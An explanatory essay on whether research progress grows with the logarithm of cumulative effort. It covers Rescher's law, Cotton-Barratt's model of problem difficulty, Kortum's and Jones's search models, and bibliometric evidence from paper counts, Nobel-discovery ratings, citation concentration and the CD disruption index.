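# Evidence that research progress grows logarithmically with cumulative effort

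## What does it mean for progress to grow with the logarithm of effort?

Returns to research are logarithmic when each doubling of the total effort put into a field adds the same amount of progress. A field that has absorbed 100 researcher-years of work needs another 100 for its next step forward, then 200 more for a step of the same size, and 400 more for the one after that. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of this kind for natural science in 1978. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4* of a series on how to prioritise research, argued that the same law applies to any area with many dissimilar problems, including lobbying and industrial innovation.

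The shape of the curve matters to people choosing between causes because it determines how much more a newcomer can add to a less crowded field. Under logarithmic returns, an extra researcher achieves ten times as much in a field with a tenth of the accumulated effort, other things being equal, whereas under linear returns they would achieve the same in either field.

### The formula

The claim is that B = k log R + c, where B is progress (benefits, in Cotton-Barratt's version), R is cumulative effort, meaning all the research input the field has received up to a given date, and k and c are constants. With natural logarithms, doubling R adds k log 2, or about 0.69k, to B, whatever the size of R. The constant c only sets the zero point for B, so it doesn't affect the difference in progress between two dates.

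The marginal return is the extra progress that one more unit of effort produces at the field's present size. It is the slope of the curve, k/R, so doubling the past effort halves the return on the next unit. In Cotton-Barratt's example, the next unit of effort in a field with 1,000 units behind it should yield a fifth of what it yielded at 200. Rescher's law has the same slope, with information in place of effort. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, knowledge grows in inverse proportion to the information already at hand.

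Suppose that progress means solved problems, all of equal worth, and that each doubling of cumulative effort solves ten of them. That makes k about 14.4. The field solves ten problems between 100 and 200 researcher-years, and ten more between 200 and 400. The next solution takes about 7 researcher-years when the total is 100, 14 when it is 200, and 28 when it is 400. The 20 problems solved between 100 and 400 researcher-years took an average of only 15 researcher-years each, so anyone at 400 who used that average to predict the effort needed for the next solution would be too optimistic.

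The formula cannot hold at every level of effort. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as R approaches zero and rises without limit as R grows, but progress cannot be unlimited in a field with a finite number of questions. Cotton-Barratt therefore claims only that the formula holds "over a reasonable range", and expects it to fail at the very start and the very end of a field.

### Progress over time

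Researchers can't observe the curve directly, because they can't rerun a field's history with a different budget. They can observe how effort and progress changed over the years. If total effort grows exponentially at a rate g, then R = R₀e^(gt), where R₀ is the total at the starting date. Substituting this into the formula gives B = kgt plus a constant, so progress rises linearly, by kg every year. If total effort in the example field grew by 7 percent a year, it would double about every ten years. The field would then solve ten problems per decade, and each decade would take twice as much effort as the one before.

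Cotton-Barratt illustrates how to estimate k from trends in investment and results. If investment in medical research grows by 3 percent a year, and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade, then each 3 percent increase in total resources has added 0.6 months. At that rate, a doubling takes about 23 years and adds roughly 14 months. The figures are hypothetical, and the calculation attributes the whole gain to research, but the method requires only two trends that governments already publish.

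*Is Science Slowing Down?*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, works out what a linear relation would have meant for the American economy. The economy grew by about 2 percent a year in 1930, and the number of researchers has since increased about 25-fold, so if growth had risen in proportion, it would now be 50 percent a year. The essay concludes that steady progress from exponentially growing inputs ought to be the default expectation. This goes a little further than the example allows, because the example shows only that effort has grown faster than progress, which would happen under many curves besides a logarithm. If effort had grown with the square of time and progress with the square root of effort, progress would also have followed a straight line. Steady progress is therefore a test of the logarithm only where somebody has checked that effort grew exponentially.

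The table compares the logarithm with three alternatives. Each row uses constants chosen so that doubling effort from 100 to 200 researcher-years adds 10 units of progress. In the bounded case, each additional 100 researcher-years closes half the remaining gap to a ceiling, M, of 40 units.

| Curve | Formula | Gain from 100 to 200, 200 to 400 and 400 to 800 researcher-years | Marginal return | Progress over time if effort grows exponentially |
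|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | B = aR | 10, 20, 40 | constant | exponential |
| Power law (exponent ½) | B = a√R | 10, 14, 20 | falls as 1/√R | exponential, at half the growth rate of effort |
| Logarithmic | B = k log R + c | 10, 10, 10 | falls as 1/R | straight line |
| Bounded | B = M(1 − e^(−aR)) | 10, 7.5, 2.3 | falls in proportion to the remaining gap | levels off at M |

Every row but the first shows diminishing returns, so evidence of diminishing returns alone doesn't show that progress is logarithmic. A square-root law is also a serious candidate. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) found that a logarithmic law suited nineteenth-century mathematics and physics except in their early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. The difference matters considerably to someone choosing a field, because one with a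 tenth of the effort offers about three times the marginal return under a square-root law and ten times under a logarithmic one.

### Cumulative and yearly effort

R in all these formulas is the running total of effort, whereas the available statistics usually record how many people worked in a field, or how much money it spent, in a particular year. If S is this year's effort, the logarithmic formula implies that progress this year is k × S/R, so it depends on the size of this year's effort relative to all the effort that came before.

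When S has always grown at a steady rate g, the ratio S/R equals g. The total R and the yearly figure S then grow at the same rate, so either can be used to test the corollary. The total can also be calculated as R = S/g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used this relation to estimate how much of a product factories had made before the surviving records begin. Similarly, a field that now employs 100 researchers and has always grown by 5 percent a year has accumulated 2,000 researcher-years of effort. If it had always grown by 20 percent a year, the total would be only 500.

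When effort grows unevenly, yearly and cumulative effort give different predictions. If the field with 2,000 researcher-years freezes its staff at 100, yearly effort stops growing, so the logarithm of yearly effort predicts no further progress. But cumulative effort still rises by 5 percent in the first year and doubles in 20 years. With ten problems per doubling, the field should solve ten more in those 20 years and another ten in the following 40. If the field instead doubles its staff overnight, yearly effort jumps by 100 percent, while cumulative effort grows by 10 percent over the next year rather than 5. Progress runs at twice its old pace for a while, then gradually returns to that pace as cumulative effort catches up, provided that the staff resumes its earlier growth of 5 percent.

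Young fields depart from steady growth in a different way, because their cumulative effort grows fastest at the start, when little earlier work has accumulated. A field that starts with 10 people and grows by 20 percent a year has accumulated 10, 22 and about 36 researcher-years by the end of its first, second and third years. Its cumulative effort grows by 120 percent and then by 65 percent, and after a decade is still growing by 24 percent a year. A logarithmic law would predict that progress in such a field starts fast and slows towards a steady rate, even though the staff grew by 20 percent every year.

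The data in Lafond and colleagues give some idea of how often this matters, though they concern manufacturing output rather than research. For most of their 51 products, yearly and cumulative production grew at nearly the same rate. For solar panels, the rates were 31.5 and 31.8 percent, both in logarithmic terms. The gap was wider for products whose production fluctuated more, such as black-and-white televisions, at 9.3 and 13.0 percent. The rates match closely partly because the formula for the starting total assumes steady growth. Cotton-Barratt's medical example makes the same assumption when it treats 3 percent annual growth in investment as 3 percent annual growth in total resources.

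### The unit of progress

The shape of the curve also depends on the unit used to measure progress. Suppose that the density of transistors on a chip, D, grows as a power of effort, R, so that D = ARⁿ, where A and n are constants. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ D = n log₂ R + log₂ A, where log₂ D is the number of times density has doubled. Progress measured in doublings therefore grows logarithmically with effort, even though density itself follows a power law.

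*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that chip density rose by about 35 percent a year for nearly half a century. Over that time, the number of effective researchers behind each doubling (research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers) grew more than 18-fold, or about 6.8 percent a year. If cumulative effort R grew at that same rate, density rose with roughly the fifth power of R, and each doubling of effort multiplied density by about 35. The marginal return to chip research would then have risen steeply if measured in transistors, but fallen as 1/R if measured in doublings of density, with each doubling of effort yielding about five.

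Bloom and colleagues measure progress in proportional improvements, and by that measure research productivity fell. They concede that this is "just a convenient definition" and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. *Is Science Slowing Down?* reports an obvious objection that many people raised with Michael Webb, a co-author, at a conference. The paper compares the percentage increase in transistors with the absolute number of scientists, but if both are plotted in absolute numbers, the curves rise together and nothing seems to have declined. Webb answered that discoveries in this field produce percentage gains. A new material that makes transistors 5 percent smaller along one dimension allows 5 percent more of them on the chip, whether it held a hundred before or a million.

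This seems right for chips, because an improvement in fabrication acts on every transistor at once. It is less clear whether it applies to fields where discoveries add up instead of multiplying. A treatment for one cancer saves some number of years of life, but it does not raise what every earlier treatment achieved by a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues change the unit for medicine, where, as an essay published by the OECD observes, they measure health outcomes in years of life saved. Logarithmic returns in medicine would therefore mean that the total years saved grew with the logarithm of effort, while in chips they would mean that the number of doublings did.

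A separate argument for using percentages rests on what people care about rather than on how discoveries combine. The blog The Roots of Progress argues that "a 1% increase in GDP" is more meaningful than an increase of $200 billion, which is plausible when comparing economies of very different sizes. But this argument applies only to GDP, and doesn't establish that percentages are the right measure for other quantities, such as the number of theorems proved.

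Without a reason like this for preferring one unit, the phrase "logarithmic returns" is meaningless, because any rise in progress with effort is logarithmic on some scale. Even the linear row of the table becomes logarithmic if progress is counted in doublings. For choosing between causes, the natural unit is the good that the research does, in years of healthy life or whatever else the chooser values. A logarithmic curve for chip density would yield logarithmic benefits only if each doubling of density did people as much good as the one before. Showing that would take evidence about the uses of computers as well as about the research.

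## Where does the claim come from, and why might it hold?

Nicholas Rescher measured progress by counting first-rate discoveries. According to Cotton-Barratt's summary, Rescher's argument in *Scientific Progress* (1978) started from the observation that these discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources devoted to science grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, so Rescher inferred them from the historical record and only then looked for a mechanism that could explain them.

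### Rescher's discoveries and instruments

The argument depends on which discoveries count as first-rate, and Rescher seems to have settled this partly with a formula. According to *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, his principle rests in part on Lotka's law, the observation that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². He graded scientific work by quality, with higher grades growing more slowly. Middle grades grow as a fractional power of total output, such as its square root, while first-rate work grows as its logarithm. If a field's literature expands from 10,000 papers to a million, the square-root grade grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, but first-rate work grows by only 50%.

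A count made this way can't provide independent support for the law. If total output grows in proportion to effort, then anything that grows as the logarithm of output also grows as the logarithm of effort, regardless of what scientists discovered. Testing the law requires a list of important discoveries or contributors compiled without using the formula.

Rescher attributed the pattern to the limits of scientific instruments. *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (Rescher 1996) compares research to exploration, with physical conditions such as temperature, pressure and field strength in place of geography. Human senses evolved for everyday conditions, so early scientists could explore those with little equipment. Their successors have needed telescopes, particle accelerators and vacuum pumps to reach more extreme conditions. Rescher illustrates the limits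 of instruments with the physicist Arthur Eddington's image of a fisherman who trawls with a two-inch mesh and so never catches a smaller fish.

Instruments improve in generations, each roughly ten times better than the last in precision, power or some other capacity. A new generation makes a batch of major discoveries possible. Once scientists have made them, the field reaches "discovery saturation", and further major findings have to wait for the next generation. Rescher thinks that nature still has interesting phenomena to find but that reaching them takes more and more resources, and he calls the process an arms race against nature.

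This account produces a logarithm if each generation of instruments costs ten times as much as the last and yields the same number of major findings, say 20. Progress then rises by 20 findings with each tenfold increase in spending. The weak point is the assumption that the yield stays constant. Rescher holds that nature's processes are uniform across the range of physical conditions. If that meant equal numbers of phenomena per degree of temperature, an instrument that reached ten times as far as the last would reveal about ten times as many new phenomena, and findings would rise in proportion to cost. The logarithm requires equal numbers per order of magnitude (as many between 10 and 100 degrees as between 100 and 1,000), and the exploration analogy gives no reason to expect that.

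Cotton-Barratt also objects that the model applies only in fairly restricted domains. Mathematics, for example, doesn't depend on instruments like particle accelerators. Yet *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* found no difference between mathematics and physics in how well the law fitted. If that result is right, instruments can't fully explain the law.

### Cotton-Barratt's model

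Cotton-Barratt worked in the opposite direction, building a model of research problems and deriving logarithmic returns from it. He found Rescher's work only because the prediction gave him better search terms. He thinks this order has an advantage because researchers can use a general model to identify the features that produce the pattern, and then predict which other fields should show it, including those with no data.

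He started with a single problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose a problem will take between 1 and 1,000 researcher-years, and nobody has reason to favour one order of magnitude over another. Ten researcher-years of work then give a one-in-three chance of a solution, 100 give two in three, and 1,000 guarantee it. The expected benefit rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effort, although the work yields no benefit until the problem is solved.

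A field contains many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argues that with enough of them, the actual results should follow the same curve as the expected results. Each problem has a difficulty, the work needed to solve it, and a benefit. He assumes that difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many problems take 10 to 100 units of work as take 100 to 1,000. He also assumes that a problem's benefit isn't significantly correlated with its difficulty. Finally, the distribution of benefits can't be too heavy-tailed, which rules out fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next best. Progress in such a field would come in a single jump, and the single-problem model would describe it better.

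The returns also depend on the order in which researchers tackle the problems. In the simplest case, they start with the easiest. Suppose ten problems take about 1 unit of effort each, ten take about 10, and ten take about 100. The three batches take 10, 100 and 1,000 units, so each new batch takes nine or ten times as much effort as all the earlier ones combined. But because benefits are unrelated to difficulty, each batch yields about the same benefit. The field therefore gains a roughly constant amount each time its total effort grows about tenfold or, if difficulty is spread more smoothly, each time it doubles.

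Researchers who knew both the difficulty and the benefit of every problem would do better to start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. Returns are still roughly logarithmic over a middle range, although not necessarily the same range as before, so long as benefits vary less than difficulties do. For example, if difficulties differ by a factor of 1,000 and benefits by a factor of five, the ratio depends mostly on difficulty, so the best problems to start with are usually easy ones.

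At the other extreme, researchers who know nothing about the problems might work on all of them at once, with equal effort on each. They also solve the easiest problems first, but by then they have put just as much work into the harder ones. Cotton-Barratt expects real fields to fall between full knowledge and no knowledge, so he treats the two cases as bounds on how efficiently researchers choose problems.

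He modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems in a spreadsheet to see how far parallel work departs from a logarithm. The first problem takes 1 unit of work, and each later one takes 1.05 times as much as the one before. The hardest takes 125 units, and all 100 together take about 2,610 (his figure of 2,484 leaves out the last problem). The table applies his set-up to both parallel and easiest-first work.

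| Total effort | Solved, easiest first | Cost of the next solution | Solved, in parallel | Cost of the next solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 58 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 98 | 81 | 47 |

Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, the effort needed for the next solution roughly doubles under easiest-first work, as the logarithmic law predicts. Under parallel work it rises by a factor of only about 1.4, so the marginal return falls more slowly than the law predicts. This is because effort becomes more concentrated as problems are solved. Each new unit of work is split among 42 unsolved problems after 1,000 units, but among only 19 after 2,000. The distortion is much smaller in a field that is further from completion. When Cotton-Barratt doubled the number of problems to 200 and kept the ratio at 1.05, the marginal return under parallel work fell by a factor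 of 1.9 over the same interval.

Cotton-Barratt suspects that the distortion is mostly an artefact of the model's fixed list of problems. Work in a real field usually raises new questions, so researchers spread their effort over more problems as time goes on. He mentions the classification of finite simple groups, a project to list every member of one family of mathematical structures, as a possible exception. The point about new questions seems right, but it creates a difficulty for the rest of the model. If some of the new questions are easy, they replenish the stock of easy problems, and returns may fall more slowly than 1/R for a different reason.

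He applies the same reasoning outside research. People can improve their lives in ways that range in cost over many orders of magnitude, from clean drinking water to a mansion, and they tend to buy the cheapest and most useful first. This would explain why quality of life appears to rise roughly with the logarithm of consumption. Since little in the model is specific to science, whether it applies in a particular case depends heavily on whether its assumptions hold there.

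### What if difficulties are not evenly spread?

The assumption that each order of magnitude contains about the same number of problems does most of the work in this model. To see how much, let N be the number of problems easier than D, and suppose that N = cDᵃ, where c and a are positive constants. Researchers solve the easiest problems first. The number of problems with difficulties between x and x + dx is acxᵃ⁻¹dx, and each takes x units of work, so the total effort needed to solve everything up to difficulty D is

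R = ∫₀ᴰ acxᵃ dx = (ac/(1+a)) D^(1+a).

This makes D proportional to R^(1/(1+a)). Substituting that into the formula for N gives a power law, with the number of solved problems growing as R^(a/(1+a)). If the problems are equally valuable, the marginal return falls as 1/R^(1/(1+a)). The table gives the results for several values of a, and its last column compares two fields that differ only in accumulated effort.

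| a | Number of problems per order of magnitude, relative to the one below | Solved problems grow as | Marginal return in a field with a tenth of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 1 | log R | 10 times as high |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | R^0.09 | 8.1 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | R^0.33 | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 10 | R^0.5 | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 100 | R^0.67 | 2.2 times |

At a = 1, problems are spread evenly over difficulty, so as many take between 100 and 101 units of effort as between 1 and 2, and the number solved grows with the square root of total effort. As a approaches zero, the power law approaches the logarithm, and the two become hard to distinguish in practice. With a = 0.1, if the first doubling of effort solves ten problems, the next two doublings solve about 10.7 and 11.3. Under logarithmic growth, each doubling would solve ten.

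The assumption can also fail in the other direction, with the number of problems shrinking by a constant factor from one order of magnitude to the next. The field then contains a finite number of problems, and progress levels off towards a ceiling. The logarithm is the boundary between power laws and bounded curves, and a field's distribution would fall exactly on that boundary only by coincidence or for some reason specific to the field.

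For total benefits to grow logarithmically, the problems in each order of magnitude of difficulty must have the same total value, so their benefits matter as well as their number. Suppose that problems are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, but that a problem's benefit rises with the square root of its difficulty. The problems in each order of magnitude are then worth about three times as much as those in the one below, and total benefits grow as the square root of effort. If the easy problems are instead the most valuable, as Cotton-Barratt concedes they sometimes are, benefits level off.

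The best argument for an even spread is that someone who has no idea how hard a problem is shouldn't favour one order of magnitude over another. But this justifies an expectation about one problem better than a claim about how many problems of each difficulty a field contains. That claim is empirical, and one source of evidence is how long mathematicians have taken to prove conjectures. Cotton-Barratt presents the law as a first approximation. He uses it when he wants a fast answer, partly because he can do so without knowing how far through a field researchers have got.

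### Searching for the best technique

Adding up the benefits of solved problems makes less sense when a new technique replaces the old one, as often happens in industry. A factory uses the best process available and gains nothing from the second best. In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, Kortum (1994) modelled this situation to explain why productivity had risen in the United States, and the number of industrial researchers had risen dramatically, while American inventors were patenting at about the same rate as before. In France, Germany and the United Kingdom, patents granted to domestic residents also showed no trend between 1952 and 1990.

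In Kortum's model, each new idea is a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques. The inventor receives a patent only if the technique is better than every earlier one for making the same product. The distribution doesn't change, so as the best technique improves, fewer draws beat it.

After K draws, the chance that the next one will set a record is about 1/K, because the new draw is as likely to be the best as any earlier one. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that for large K this relation holds whatever the distribution, apart from some random variation. The expected number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which grows as log K. It is 5.2 after 100 draws, 5.9 after 200 and 6.6 after 400. If the number of draws grows exponentially over time, records arrive at a steady rate. This reproduces Rescher's pattern of discoveries without assuming anything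 about instruments or the difficulty of problems, provided a first-rate discovery is one that beats everything before it.

How much each record improves on the last depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which describes how rare the very best techniques are. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds a quality z falls as z^(−β). Roughly one draw in K should beat the best of K draws, so K × z^(−β) ≈ 1, and z grows as K^(1/β). With β = 5, each doubling of the number of draws raises the quality of the best technique by about 15 percent. In an exponential distribution, the chance falls as e^(−θz), where θ is a constant, and the same reasoning gives z ≈ (log K)/θ. A thinner tail gives even slower growth, and if quality has an upper limit, the best technique can only approach it. The same search process can therefore produce a power law, a logarithm or a bounded curve.

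Kortum chose the Pareto distribution because the data seemed to require it. If patents arrive at a constant rate and productivity grows by a constant percentage, the average patent must represent a constant percentage improvement, and he shows that this implies a Pareto distribution. According to *Innovation as a search process*, a short teaching note on the model, the average improvement is 1/(β − 1), or 25 percent when β = 5. Kortum, like Rescher, inferred the mechanism from steady progress, so the model explains steady progress but isn't separate evidence for it.

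Kortum (1997) states in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* that the growth rate of productivity is proportional to the growth rate of the stock of past research. Productivity therefore follows a power law in that stock, which means that the number of improvements of a fixed percentage grows logarithmically with it. In Kortum's model, β also measures how quickly research gets harder, because doubling the quality of the best technique cuts the chance of beating it by a factor of 2^β, or 32 when β = 5.

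Kortum relied on flat patent counts, which are open to dispute. He left out foreign patents, which had grown rapidly, and he assumed that inventors patent a constant share of their inventions. Jones cites evidence that the number of patents per year has risen substantially, which doesn't fit a model where that number stays constant.

Jones offers an alternative in which ideas are recipes that combine existing ingredients. N ingredients can form 2^N recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number. If the quality of recipes has an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of 2^N, which is proportional to N. The best quality therefore grows logarithmically with the number of recipes but linearly with the number of ingredients.

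What researchers have to do determines which of these describes the return to effort. In Jones's model, researchers who add an ingredient to the "cookbook" also learn the quality of every recipe that uses it. If they had to test those recipes one at a time, the 30th ingredient alone would require more than 500 million tests, and returns to testing would be logarithmic again. Combining ingredients therefore improves the returns only if researchers can find the good recipes without testing most of the bad ones.

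The fixed distribution in Kortum's earlier model is also questionable. *Innovation as a search process* points out that if a constant number of researchers keep drawing from the same distribution, innovations eventually become so rare that growth falls to zero. It argues that researchers instead learn from the state of the art and aim at more advanced techniques. If the whole distribution improves in step with the best technique, a constant number of researchers can produce innovations at a constant rate. Each extra year of effort would then bring the same average percentage gain, so returns measured in percentages would be linear.

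The 1997 version of Kortum's model lets past research improve the distribution, but *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* explains that if these spillovers were too strong, patents per researcher would not have fallen. This is a reasonable argument against the extreme case in which returns don't diminish at all, although it relies on patents being a fair measure of invention.

### Can reasoning do better?

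The search model also describes someone who thinks of many plans and chooses the best. If the quality of the plans has an exponential or thinner tail, the expected quality of the best plan grows no faster than the logarithm of the number considered, even if the person always recognises it. To do better by this method, they would need a source of ideas with a heavier tail. They could also improve one plan repeatedly, and returns would then depend on how quickly the improvements shrink.

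A participant in the LessWrong discussion *why do people think intelligence will be easy* gives a different reason to expect good returns. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy allows someone to plan ten times further ahead with the same final accuracy, so the participant thinks the small percentage gain understates what greater accuracy is worth. The participant still accepts that returns probably diminish at some point.

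The arithmetic is correct if every step of a plan has to succeed and each succeeds independently. If each step has a 0.99 probability of success, a plan with 69 steps has an even chance of working. At 0.999, a plan with 693 steps does. Someone who can notice and correct mistakes would get further at either level of accuracy, so the gain from greater accuracy might be smaller or larger than tenfold.

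But the argument leaves out how much effort the extra accuracy takes. If each tenfold cut in the error rate takes ten times as much total effort, the feasible length of a plan grows in proportion to effort, which is much better than logarithmic. If each cut takes 100 times as much effort, length grows as the square root of effort. In both cases, progress measured by the number of tenfold cuts is logarithmic. The example therefore gives a good reason to measure reasoning by what people can do with it, but it can't establish better than logarithmic returns without data on how accuracy rises with effort. Even then, the benefits would grow as fast as plan length only if a plan ten times as long were worth close to ten times as much.

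## What do counts of papers, discoveries and citations show?

Rescher inferred logarithmic returns from exponential growth in scientific effort and steady growth in first-rate discoveries. The first trend has strong support. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, argued in the early 1960s that the scientific literature was growing exponentially, and later researchers have agreed, though they differ on the rate. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, cites one estimate of about 5 percent a year and another of 8 to 9 percent. At those rates, the yearly number of papers doubles about every 15 or 9 years, or roughly three and a half to six times in half a century.

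Papers are an imperfect measure of effort, because scientists can publish more without doing more research. But paper counts can still be used to test whether progress is logarithmic in effort if the number of papers, P, has grown as a power of effort, R. If P = Rᵐ, then log P = m log R, so progress that is logarithmic in papers is also logarithmic in effort, with a different constant. Errors in measuring important output are a more serious problem, because they can make one type of curve look like another.

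### First-rate contributors

*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, is the most direct test. It compares the number of first-rate contributors to mathematics and physics with each field's manpower. In the nineteenth century, the number of first-rate contributors grew as the logarithm of manpower, but in the fields' early phases it grew as the square root. The abstract gives no measure of how well either curve fits.

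The logarithm also fits less well over short periods, so it could describe a century of mathematics fairly well but predict individual decades badly. If it held exactly, the ratio of the rise in first-rate contributors to the rise in the logarithm of manpower would be the same in every period. Wagner-Döbler found that this ratio fluctuated strongly, which he took as a sign that science advances in cycles.

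The result also depends on the standard of quality. When Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of leading mathematicians, returns were constant or even increasing. Only the number of leading mathematicians grew logarithmically, and that number depends on someone's judgment of who qualifies. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good proxy for progress. One reason for doubt is that a count of leading mathematicians could partly measure fame, because historians may remember only a limited number of names from each generation, however many people did important work.

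### The range of topics

Milojević avoided judgements of quality by measuring how many different topics scientists write about. She split article titles into phrases, removed general words such as "study" and "effect", and counted the different phrases in each batch of 10,000 phrases, which came from roughly 3,000 articles. The fixed batch size matters because a longer text nearly always contains more different phrases, even if its subject is no broader.

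| Field | Articles | Period | Recent doubling time of yearly articles | Fastest growth in topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (American Physical Society journals) | 441,623 | 1893–2009 | 16 years | late 1950s to mid-1980s |
| Astronomy (four main journals) | 155,429 | 1886–2010 | 12 years | since the late 1950s |
| Biomedicine (PubMed database) | 19,573,404 | 1946–2012 | 19 years | 1960s |

The yearly number of articles rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while the number of different phrases per batch rose only by a factor of a few. Milojević describes the growth in phrases as linear. A logarithmic law predicts linear growth in topics when papers grow exponentially, but this measure could hardly have risen much faster. A batch of 10,000 phrases can't contain more than 10,000 different ones, so a thousandfold rise was impossible. Each batch also shows how varied research was at one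 time, not how much scientists had learned by then, so a field that made deep progress on a few old questions would score badly.

The physics data are a better test, because the yearly output of papers didn't always grow steadily and was flat in the 1970s. If output had previously doubled every 16 years, the cumulative total would have been growing by about 4.3 percent a year at the start of the decade and 3 percent at the end. A logarithmic law would therefore predict slower growth in topics, yet Milojević found that topics grew fastest in that period. The data from the Second World War fit the law better. The yearly number of physics papers fell to a fifth of its earlier level, but the range of topics didn't shrink, which is what one would expect if it depended on cumulative rather than yearly effort.

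Milojević plotted the number of papers published each year on a logarithmic scale beside the number of topics. She compared the two trends by eye and didn't fit a curve to cumulative papers. On this scale the trends looked somewhat similar, although they still differed significantly in physics.

Variety rose in Milojević's fixed batches, but a simpler measure fell over the same decades. In *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, a 2021 manuscript of the paper they published in *Nature* in 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk divided the number of different words in titles by the total number of words. Between 1945 and 2010 this ratio fell by 76.5 percent in the social sciences and 88 percent in technology. But Milojević warns that the ratio depends strongly on the length of the text, and scientists wrote far more titles in 2010 than in 1945, so at least some of the fall probably reflects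 the volume of publishing.

*Combining keyphrase extraction and lexical diversity to characterize ideas in publication titles* (2022) describes a way to predict when a field's vocabulary will stop expanding, based on the frequencies of words in titles. If the vocabulary does level off, a bounded curve would fit its growth better than a logarithm.

### How scientists rate the best discoveries

For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, an article in The Atlantic (2018), the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare the importance of pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field. According to the blog Nanopolitan (2018), 93 physicists judged 1,370 pairs of discoveries made between 1901 and 1990. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* gives the example of comparing giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007, with the Compton effect,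 which won in 1927. Collison and Nielsen then estimated, for each decade, the probability that a respondent would prefer a randomly chosen discovery from that decade to one from another decade.

Physicists gave the highest ratings to the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed. Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018) reprints the assessment that the 1970s and 1980s "don't look so good". Ratings in chemistry and medicine changed much less.

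The number of prizes is a poor measure of the pace of discovery, because the Nobel committees can award only one prize per field each year. The quality of the winning discoveries is more informative. With ten times as many physicists at work, the best discovery of the year should be better, unless good discoveries have become harder to make. Flat ratings therefore suggest diminishing returns. They would also fit a logarithm if a steady flow of equally important discoveries amounts to linear progress over time. On that assumption, the falling ratings in physics would mean that progress there was slower than logarithmic.

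These inferences are imprecise, because a preference between two discoveries doesn't show how much more important one is. A decade whose discoveries win 60 percent of comparisons might be slightly better or many times better, so nobody can fit a returns curve to the ratings. Older discoveries have also had longer to enter textbooks and generate further work. The survey measures scientists' opinions about progress, which may partly reflect what they learned as students.

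Collison and Nielsen stopped at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the prize, as they explain in their text on Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). They found this shortage suggestive in itself. Clancy reports that, across the prizes, about 90 percent of awards before the 1970s went to papers from the previous 20 years, but by 2015 the share was closer to 50 percent. This could mean that recent work is weaker, but it could equally mean that scientists make more prizeworthy discoveries than the committees can reward, so each waits longer for a prize.

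### Attention in large fields

If important ideas are becoming rarer relative to the number of papers, this might be visible in citations. Chu and Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* and found that the most-cited papers receive a larger share of citations as a field grows. In electrical and electronic engineering, for example, the top 1 percent of papers received almost 9 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and about 17 percent when it published 100,000 (Axios, *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science*, 2021).

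Chu and Evans also compared each year's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's, and calculated what proportion of new papers ever reached the top 0.1 percent. The abstract of *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* describes the result as "ossification of canon": large numbers of new papers entrench a field's central ideas instead of replacing them. The most-cited papers in the journal *Applied Physics Letters* are not about methods, so Physics Today's *It's all too much* rejects the explanation that this happens in physics only because scientists keep citing the same methods papers. One of those most-cited papers helped Shuji Nakamura win a Nobel Prize for the blue light-emitting diode.

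These are measures of attention. Chu and Evans explain the slow turnover by arguing that scientists who face too many papers fall back on work they already know, so a valuable new idea may go unread. If that is right, the turnover shows that large fields are bad at recognising discoveries, not necessarily at making them. The explanation also depends on how many papers arrive each year, so a field that published less could recover even as its cumulative effort kept rising. The study relates the concentration of citations to the logarithm of a field's yearly papers, but that concentration doesn't measure progress, so the result doesn't show how progress grows with effort.

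### Disruptive papers

Park and colleagues used citations differently, to estimate whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. Their measure, the CD index, divides later papers into three groups: f papers cite the original paper but none of its references, b papers cite both, and r papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The index is

CD = (f − b) / (f + b + r).

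For example, if f = 10, b = 5 and r = 15 after five years, the score is 5/30, or about 0.17. Scores range from −1 to 1. A high score means that later scientists cite the paper without citing its predecessors, which Park and colleagues interpret as a sign that the paper made its predecessors obsolete. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons. It scores −0.22, although it also contributed to a Nobel Prize.

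The manuscript covers about 25 million papers. Their average five-year score fell between 1945 and 2010, from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The average score for patents fell between 1980 and 2010, from 0.30 to 0.06 in computers and communications and from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine.

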